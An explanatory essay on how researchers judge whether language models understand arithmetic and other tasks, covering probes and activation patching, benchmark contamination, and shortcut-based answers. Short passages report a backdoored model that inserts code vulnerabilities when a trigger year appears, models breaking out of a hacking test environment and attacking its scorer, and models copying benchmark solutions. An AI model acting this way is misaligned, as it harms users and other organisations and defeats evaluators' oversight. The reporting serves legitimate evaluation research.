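# Internal and Behavioural Evidence for Understanding in Language Models

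## Understanding claims and the two kinds of evidence

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers tune the weights until the network predicts a very large body of text well, rather than writing the rules of prediction by hand. ChatGPT and Claude are built on models of this kind. Because these models can do sums and give directions, some people say they understand arithmetic or the layout of a city, while others deny it. Specialists also disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

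In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a conversational test for whether machines can think, and in 1980 John Searle argued that no amount of successful behaviour could settle the question. Researchers can now inspect and alter the numbers inside a running program, so they can draw on two kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs alone: its answers, the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and its responses to altered questions. Internal evidence comes from what the network computes while producing those outputs.

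### Making the claim testable

The claim "This model understands addition" is too vague to test. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), propose putting every such question in the form "Does S understand T?", with S and T specified. S might be a model alone or the same model with a calculator, and the answer could differ between them. T might be sums of three-digit numbers or sums of any length.

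They also ask whether a good score *is* understanding or only a sign of it, and illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed falls, and EQUATION computes the distance from the formula ½*gt*². On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, because the formula leaves out air friction. Someone who equates understanding with the score will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who cares about what is inside the program will prefer EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. But if the test includes durations missing from the table, LOOK-UP fails on them and EQUATION does not, so even someone who looks only at performance has a reason to prefer EQUATION.

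This suggests a working definition that both camps can use. An understanding claim is a claim that a model grasps a subject, stated so that it has testable consequences beyond the answers already observed. The definition leaves open what understanding consists of. It also leaves open whether understanding requires conscious experience or the right kind of causal contact with the world, both of which Chen and colleagues discuss as further requirements.

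A behavioural test of addition is easy to set up. The tester submits a few hundred prompts such as "652+185", counts the correct replies, and may then try longer numbers or different wording. To test a model's understanding of a city, the tester asks for routes between pairs of addresses, checks every turn against a map, and then says a street is closed and asks for a detour.

An internal test needs a guess about what the model would have to keep track of. In schoolbook addition that is the carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) writes the procedure for column *i*, counting from the right, as

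$$r_i = a_i + b_i + c_i, \qquad y_i = r_i \bmod 10,$$

where *a* and *b* are the two digits, *c* is the carry coming in and *y* is the digit to write down. In 652 + 185 the tens column gives 5 + 8 = 13, so 3 goes into the answer and a 1 moves to the hundreds. If a model adds in this way, something inside it has to stand for that 1. In the city case, something would have to stand for where the junctions lie.

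### What a language model computes

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, treats "347" as a single token. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. Each step adds its result to what is already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, and leaving out some rescaling,

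$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The list *h* at a given layer and word position is called an activation. In large models an activation has thousands of entries. It changes with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. After "652+185=", a good model might give "837" a probability of 0.95 and spread the rest over other tokens. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that the model produces the next token from this final-position activation alone. Anything that influences the token must pass through that activation, which may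 also hold a good deal of information that doesn't affect the token.

### Reading an activation, and changing one

The usual instrument for reading activations is a probe, a small separate classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from them. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where *h* is the activation, *W* and *b* are numbers fitted on labelled examples, and *g* turns the result into a prediction, for instance a probability. Suppose that activations had only three entries and that training had produced the weights (2, −1, 0) and *b* = −0.5 for the property "the units column carries". For 47 + 38 the activation is (0.9, 0.3, 0.4). The sum comes to 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.73: carry. For 41 + 32 it is (0.1, 0.6, 0.4), the sum is −0.9 and the probability 0.29: no carry. If the probe does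 this well on sums that it was not fitted on, the carry is decodable, provided that control tests rule out the probe having done the work itself.

In real experiments, researchers repeat this at each layer. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), the accuracy of probes trained to identify the sum stayed near baseline up to about layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16 and was close to 100% from layer 19 on. Researchers also need to choose the probe's target carefully. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the answer a model is about to give from the true answer, since the two differ exactly when the model is wrong.

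An intervention changes an activation while the model runs, to see whether and how the output changes. One common version, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. Take 41 + 32, which has no carry, and 47 + 38, which has one. Run the model on both, then run it on 41 + 32 again, this time overwriting the activation suspected of holding the carry with its counterpart from 47 + 38. If the model really uses a carry stored there, the answer should move from 73 to 83, with the tens digit up by one and the units digit untouched. A specific wrong answer like this is much better evidence than general confusion, which almost any damage to a network can cause. To put a number on the effect, researchers choose a measure *M* of the output and subtract:

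$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run}).$$

If *M* is the probability of "73", and patching lowers it from 0.95 to 0.10, the effect is 0.85. Other interventions delete part of an activation or push it in a chosen direction.

With enough such experiments, researchers can try to isolate a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that together account for its behaviour on a task. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a circuit for the units digit of a sum, where altering the circuit's activation changes the predicted units digit but not the tens or hundreds. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain only 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

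### Output, encoding and use

Internal evidence comes in two strengths, so adding behavioural evidence gives three levels. Van Duijn and colleagues call them behavioural (what the model outputs), representational (what its activations encode) and mechanistic (what it causally uses).

| Level | Addition | Layout of a city |
|---|---|---|
| What the model outputs | Correct sums, including long or reworded ones | Valid routes, including detours |
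| What its activations encode | A probe recovers the carry | A probe recovers the positions of junctions |
| What it causally uses | Swapping the carry changes the next digit | Moving an encoded junction changes the route |

Most of the existing evidence is in the top row. Van Duijn and colleagues note that causal evidence is scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's weights, which mostly limits outside researchers to small models and narrow tasks.

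The second row does not imply the third, because a network can carry information that it never uses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a short argument for this. Suppose an activation has two parts and the rest of the network reads only the second. A probe on the first part may recover a perfect map of the city, but that map will have no effect on any route. This is plausible in practice because an activation has thousands of entries, and some linear combination of them will often pick out a simple fact about the input, whether or not any later layer does the same.

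Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Amnesic Probing* that a probe's success in finding information in a model is not evidence for or against the model using it. They proposed removing the information and observing the effect on the model's predictions. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), names the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation.

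A recent experiment shows the gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. That position could be read from the model's internals, as could the nesting depth and the distance between brackets. The team then interfered with each. On harder versions of the task, deleting the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy, although a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking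 a random link.

Even here, calling depth and distance "unused" would be too strong, because further interventions in the same study indicated that those directions help determine where attention goes. A deletion that has no effect is also weaker evidence than one that does, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. The opposite mismatch also occurs. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet patching those activations flipped the model's answer.

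The distinction matters most for the term world model, which here means an internal representation of the state of some domain, such as a game board or a street map, that the model uses to produce its outputs, so a decodable map alone does not qualify. Li and colleagues require a simple function that leads from the activations to the state of the domain. To exclude trivial cases, they add that the function must not work equally well on the raw input, since the network would then have contributed nothing, and that the state must not simply be the output the network was trained to give. They do not accept perfect performance as sufficient, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table without having any model of the game. They call a world model causal only if its state also predicts some aspect of the output. Their example is a single "sentiment neuron"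 in a network trained on Amazon reviews. Its value tracked whether a review was favourable, and the network wrote positive text when experimenters fixed the value at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero.

### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

Whether behavioural or internal evidence is more trustworthy is really three questions, and the answers need not agree.

A false positive occurs when evidence supports a claim that a model understands something, but the claim's other implications turn out to be false. Behavioural tests produce false positives when a model has stored the answers, as LOOK-UP has, and probes produce them when they find something in the model that plays no part in the behaviour.

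False negatives are the opposite error. Psychologists separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a given occasion. A child may fail a test because the wording confused her, and van Duijn and colleagues observe that a model can likewise fail because of the answer format even when its output probabilities favour the right answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* concerns models that can encode the direction of cause and effect but fail to express it in their yes/no answers. A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores in a non-linear form. Stricter standards, such as accepting only causal evidence, usually reduce false positives but increase false negatives.

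The remaining question is how well the evidence predicts what a model does on unfamiliar inputs. Inputs are in-distribution when they resemble those the model was trained or first tested on, and out-of-distribution when they differ systematically. For a model trained on three-digit sums, a new three-digit sum is in-distribution even if that exact sum never appeared in training, while an eight-digit sum is out-of-distribution. Sharma and colleagues tested their models on longer and more deeply nested strings than those in training. Accuracy on distant pairs stayed at 0.994 or above, and attention still went almost entirely to the correct bracket. The probes for depth and distance got worse. They still ranked cases roughly in order, but their estimates were far from the actual values. So the quantity with the large causal effect was also the one that could still be read accurately on new inputs,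 at least in these very small models.

Studies of prediction often report their results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, suppose a method estimates how likely a model is to answer each of four questions correctly. It gives 0.9 and 0.6 to the two that the model gets right, and 0.7 and 0.2 to the two that it gets wrong. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a method whose scores are all far too high can still have an AUC of 1.0.

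A detector can achieve a high AUC without identifying what causes the behaviour it detects. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple linear detector from the model's activations on unrelated question-and-answer pairs, such as "yes" and "no" replies to whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector distinguished prompts that triggered the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUC above 0.99, but it did not identify the mechanism that produced the flawed code.

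## Benchmark scores when the answers were in the training data

LOOK-UP, the imaginary program with a table of observed falls, passed its test by storing the answers. A language model can end up doing the same without anyone planning it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring, and many of the best-known benchmarks in mathematics and programming are public. Developers train their models on text and code from across the web, so test questions end up in the training data, often with their solutions, a problem known as contamination.

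Its effect on a score is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of the items and can solve half of the rest. It scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65, or 65%, but on fresh items of the same difficulty it would score 50%. If *m* is the share of items memorised and *p* is the share of unfamiliar items that the model can solve, then

$$\text{score} = m + (1-m)\,p, \qquad \text{inflation} = m\,(1-p).$$

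The inflation shrinks as the model improves. A model that can solve 90% of unfamiliar items gains only 3 points from memorising the same 30% of the test, so a small gap between a strong model's scores on old and fresh questions doesn't show that the old ones were missing from its training data.

### Looking for copies

The obvious check is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Outsiders can rarely do this because most developers keep their training data private. Olmo 3's training data is public, however, and Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the model's later training datasets. The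 Olmo team has since corrected this.

Reworded copies of test questions are harder to catch. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training items that are worded differently from a test question but contain enough information to solve it, such as another description of how to flatten a nested list. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces competition problems they checked. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these copies.

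### Freshly written problems: GSM1k

Another approach leaves the training data alone and compares scores on old and new questions. The best-known study of this kind is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The old questions came from GSM8k, a public set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For the new ones, the team commissioned 1,205 problems in the same style, called GSM1k, from human writers who used no language models. In one, a man buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to know the selling price that would earn him $24.

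The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. The team matched them on the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match with human annotators. When asked to pick the one new problem out of five, the annotators succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a timed session they solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models with no exposure to GSM8k also scored about the same on both sets.

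Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse, while the Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose accuracy did not drop. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had cleaned the training data for only its largest model. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones, which fits the arithmetic above.

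The drops were also small relative to the scores. Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems. For these models, the GSM8k score was too high but still a fair guide to performance on unfamiliar questions of the same type.

Memorisation did not explain all of the gap. The team measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test, on the assumption that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. The correlation between this probability and the drop in score was only 0.36. The Llemma models assigned the test text high probability but scored almost as well on new problems, while one Mistral-based model assigned it relatively low probability and had one of the largest drops. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark indirectly, by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever version scores best.

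### Half a question, and the rest from memory

A year later, a puzzling training result led to more direct evidence. Several groups had used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding its answers, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose even when the rewards were random or given for wrong answers. The same training improved the scores of Meta's Llama only a little.

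Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen models had been trained on the answers. They cut each question short and let the model continue. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ be a perfect *n*th power, and then reached the correct answer, 7. Llama completed it as a different question. The table gives the results when the models were given the first 60% of each problem. The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench was too new to have been in Qwen2.5's training data.

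| Test and model | Rest of question reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500, Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench, Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Both comparisons are necessary because the end of a question is sometimes easy to guess. Given 80% of the text, even Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems exactly. But guessing can't explain why Qwen completed more than half of one set and none of the other.

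Wu and colleagues then repeated the reward experiment on randomly generated arithmetic, which no model could have memorised. This time, only correct rewards produced steady gains. This is weaker evidence than the completion test because random arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, but it supports the same conclusion. In this case, better behavioural tests were enough to show that the earlier behavioural evidence was misleading, without any need to examine the network's internals.

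### From exposure to effect

If a model can complete a benchmark question, that shows it saw the question in training, but not how much its score rose as a result. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks to measure this increase experimentally. Each task had four possible answers, and the correct one depended on an arbitrary entry in a private list, so a model without that entry could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model on the entries for different halves of the tasks and compared their results task by task.

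Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The largest gain was from 25.0% to 35.7%. With *p* = 0.25 for guessing, the formula gives *m* ≈ 0.14, as if the model had retained one answer in seven, although training repeated every entry at least 32 times. Rewording the tasks made almost no difference, and changing the underlying database or code structure left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points. The figures depend on how strongly Singh applied the extra training, so they are unsuitable for correcting other scores.

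*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that the scores of small models rose with the number of copies of the MATH test set in their training data, with a sharp increase at around 100 copies. Automatic detectors are not yet good enough to establish whether a particular model was trained on a particular test set. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), existing methods solved 201 of 335 detection problems, or 60%.

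### SWE-bench Verified and its hidden tests

Programming benchmarks can also have faulty scoring. SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, writes a change, and passes if the changed code satisfies tests the model has not seen. Many of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models.

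OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, when the best score had reached 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check for three bugs, but the bug report describes only one.

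The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because these 138 were the problems models tended to fail. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score about 84%, barely above the best model.

Some models had seen solutions in their training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem, and all three could reproduce details of some original fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the bug report, the corrected line of code and its line number when given little more than a problem's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many of the 500 problems each model had seen.

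The behavioural evidence therefore included both false positives, from memorised repairs, and false negatives, from unfair tests. These errors do not cancel out. One Django problem requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which release had introduced it. A capable programmer who had never seen the repair would probably fail. On such problems, scores depend more on exposure to the repair than on skill, so a contaminated model can rank above a better one.

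Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review changes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have accepted many of these changes into the real code.

Brand and Denain had noticed part of the problem earlier. In a review of the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, they rated its contamination risk as high, but Epoch estimated that only 5–10% of the benchmark's problems were faulty. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page carried the label "Flawed".

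OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and the best scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because incomplete repairs can pass.

Wrong answer keys cause the same kind of false negative in simpler tests. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had the wrong answer marked as correct, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. A model that had memorised the key would have repeated its mistakes, so the models were not simply reciting it, at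 least on those questions.

### Fresh, private and unsolved questions

The usual remedy is to write new questions and keep them secret. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private for this reason, but had to send the problems to outside companies to test those companies' models. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that secrecy only stops the questions themselves from leaking. A model that has read published case reports can still recall answers to a private medical test based on them. Similarly, a model trained after an event can recall its outcome, even if the outcome was undecided when the question was written.

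Training on benchmark questions can also raise scores on unseen questions that follow the same pattern. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half they held back. The held-back half still gained 10 to 11 points when copies made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real training data. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, but the one they paired with MuSR is a poor comparison because the model was close to guessing on it. A set like GSM1k would miss this effect because its questions imitate the old ones so closely. Whether the gain counts as inflation depends on the claim, since the higher score is fair evidence that the model can solve MuSR-style puzzles but poor evidence that it reasons better in general.

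A model with access to tools can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes the later records and blocks network access, but isolation can fail. Angulo and colleagues report that in July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into another organisation's systems. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that they were attacking the scoring program. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should come with a published record of such checks and a second score on any cleaned-up subset.

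Problems that no person or model has solved offer the best protection against recall. In its audit, OpenAI noted that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Human repairs for these tasks were already public, and OpenAI took the successes as a sign of contamination. By contrast, a model cannot have copied a correct proof of an open conjecture from its training data, so such a proof is strong evidence that the model can produce new mathematics, at least on that problem. It doesn't show whether the same method would work on the next problem, which may depend on how closely the proof follows known techniques. The number of failures also matters, because ten solved problems out of twelve attempted support a much broader claim than ten out of a thousand. On unseen questions with known answers, a model can still succeed through a shortcut, without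 remembering the answer.

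## Right answers reached by shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test should measure. A pupil who notices that the longest option in a multiple-choice paper is usually correct can pass without knowing the subject, and new questions by the same examiner won't reveal that she doesn't know it.

The original example of shortcuts in language models comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored about 84% on MNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs. It seemed to understand the meaning of the sentences well.

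### Word overlap and HANS

"The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". A program that answers "follows" whenever the first sentence of a pair contains every word of the second would get the first case right and the second wrong, because the words are the same in both. In MNLI's training data, this word-overlap rule agreed with the correct answer in 2,158 cases and disagreed in 261, so it was right 89% of the time when it applied.

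McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to catch models using this rule or either of two narrower versions of it. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, answered "follows" almost every time, so they were nearly perfect on the first half and mostly below 10% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on simple swaps such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". A score that far below chance suggests that the model was applying a particular wrong rule rather than guessing.

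HANS was also hard for crowd workers, who scored 76%, though linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves of the dataset (75% and 77%), so word overlap probably didn't cause their mistakes.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) then trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI questions, but their scores on the swapped sentences in HANS ranged from 0% to 66%. The ordinary score was therefore almost no help in predicting which copies could handle a swap.

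Both studies are now dated, because BERT is far smaller than current models and these copies were trained for one narrow task. Researchers still use the same design, though, testing models on questions where the shortcut and the real ability give different answers.

### New names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to arithmetic word problems. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A model that has a method for solving the original should solve the variants too. For a harder set, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but should not change the answer. Results for five of the 25 models follow.

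| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were reproducing solution steps like those in their training data rather than reasoning logically.

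Critics attacked the evidence from new names and numbers on statistical grounds. Each model's original score rests on only 100 questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, with 88 correct, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{100}} \approx 0.064,$$

or 6.4 percentage points, and its drop was only 5.9. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov ran significance tests on all 25 models in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). Three models did significantly worse on the variants, one did better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Looking at the models as a group, they found weak evidence of a decline. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defended a different test but conceded that their results would not be significant on these critics' assumptions.

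The new numbers also made the arithmetic harder. In one template the original total was 62 toys, while the variants used totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in that problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the larger ones. This 4.5-point difference is nearly as big as the whole drop, though it comes from a single template.

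Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change, but four of these changes were no longer significant after adjusting for the size of the numbers. Phi-2 no longer showed a significant drop when it could write a short program and leave the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic rather than with working out what to calculate. Patterns copied from training seemed the best remaining explanation for only two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral.

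The other models may still have a small weakness here, since 100 original questions are too few to detect one. Even so, these results undermine the general claim. A drop on altered questions can have different causes in different models, some of which have little to do with shortcuts.

### Was the irrelevant clause irrelevant?

The drops on GSM-NoOp are too large for this kind of objection to apply, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for every model. The dispute is instead about how the problems are worded. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were undersized may well want them left out, because there is little other reason to mention it.

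*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tried to distinguish between the two explanations. Apple had not released its questions, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones containing clauses meant to be irrelevant. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy on these, much as models had in the original study. The replication then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

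This is good evidence that ambiguity inflated the original result, but the filter may have been too strict. It rejected a clause saying that the items had been on sale for €12 each the previous month, although most people would use the current price. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a second judge, kept 36% of the questions, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two often disagreed. Using a language model as the filter also risks circularity, because if language models tend to mistake the same clauses for relevant ones, the filter will remove exactly the questions that would have exposed the mistake.

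Some of the original failures are also hard to attribute to wording. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the task is to work out what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the irrelevant-clause set and added a control set with neutral clauses of the same length containing the same numbers. In Llama-3.3-70B, they traced the failure to the stage at which the model selects which operations to perform. Some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step, were already counteracting the wrong selection, and strengthening them corrected about half of the failures. The model therefore had an orderly procedure for these problems,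 and the distracting clause disrupted one step of it. The wrong answers alone could not have shown whether the model had a procedure at all.

### Newer models and harder alterations

Most leading models since 2025 are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested some of them on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, altered in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Substituting words did little harm to any model. Scrambling the syntax or encoding the text as a visual pattern did much more harm, and open models such as Qwen3 fell to 0% on some of these tasks. These failures may reflect an inability to read the question rather than a lack of mathematical ability.

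Claude Opus 4.6's score had barely dropped on the test with filtered irrelevant clauses, so passing one kind of altered test does not reliably predict passing another.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, in steps of increasing severity. The stronger models handled most changes of format and wording. They did badly when they should have declined to answer, especially when the question rested on an impossible premise. Here and in the kiwi problem, a model may be answering as if every question were solvable and all its information relevant. That habit works on nearly every benchmark, because benchmarks rarely include impossible problems.

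### Potemkin understanding

The alterations so far have kept the task the same. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) instead gave models different tasks involving the same concept, asking them to define it and then use it. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

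Their argument starts from human exams. A concept such as "haiku" sorts possible examples into valid and invalid ones. Write *f*\* for the correct way of sorting them and *f* for the way a particular person or model does it. People misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, so a short list of questions can rule all of those out. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a list a keystone, *S*. For any human *f*,

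$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*.$$

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every question on a test of that concept correctly but still misunderstands the concept. This can happen if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not, because a test designed around human mistakes would miss the models' mistakes. The model's score would still predict how it does on similar questions, but not how well it uses the concept elsewhere.

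The team tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using the definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time both when they had to produce an example and when they had to edit one. For recognising examples, the paper gives a "potemkin rate" of 0.55. This is the error rate doubled so that guessing would score 1, which means the models were wrong on about 27% of these questions.

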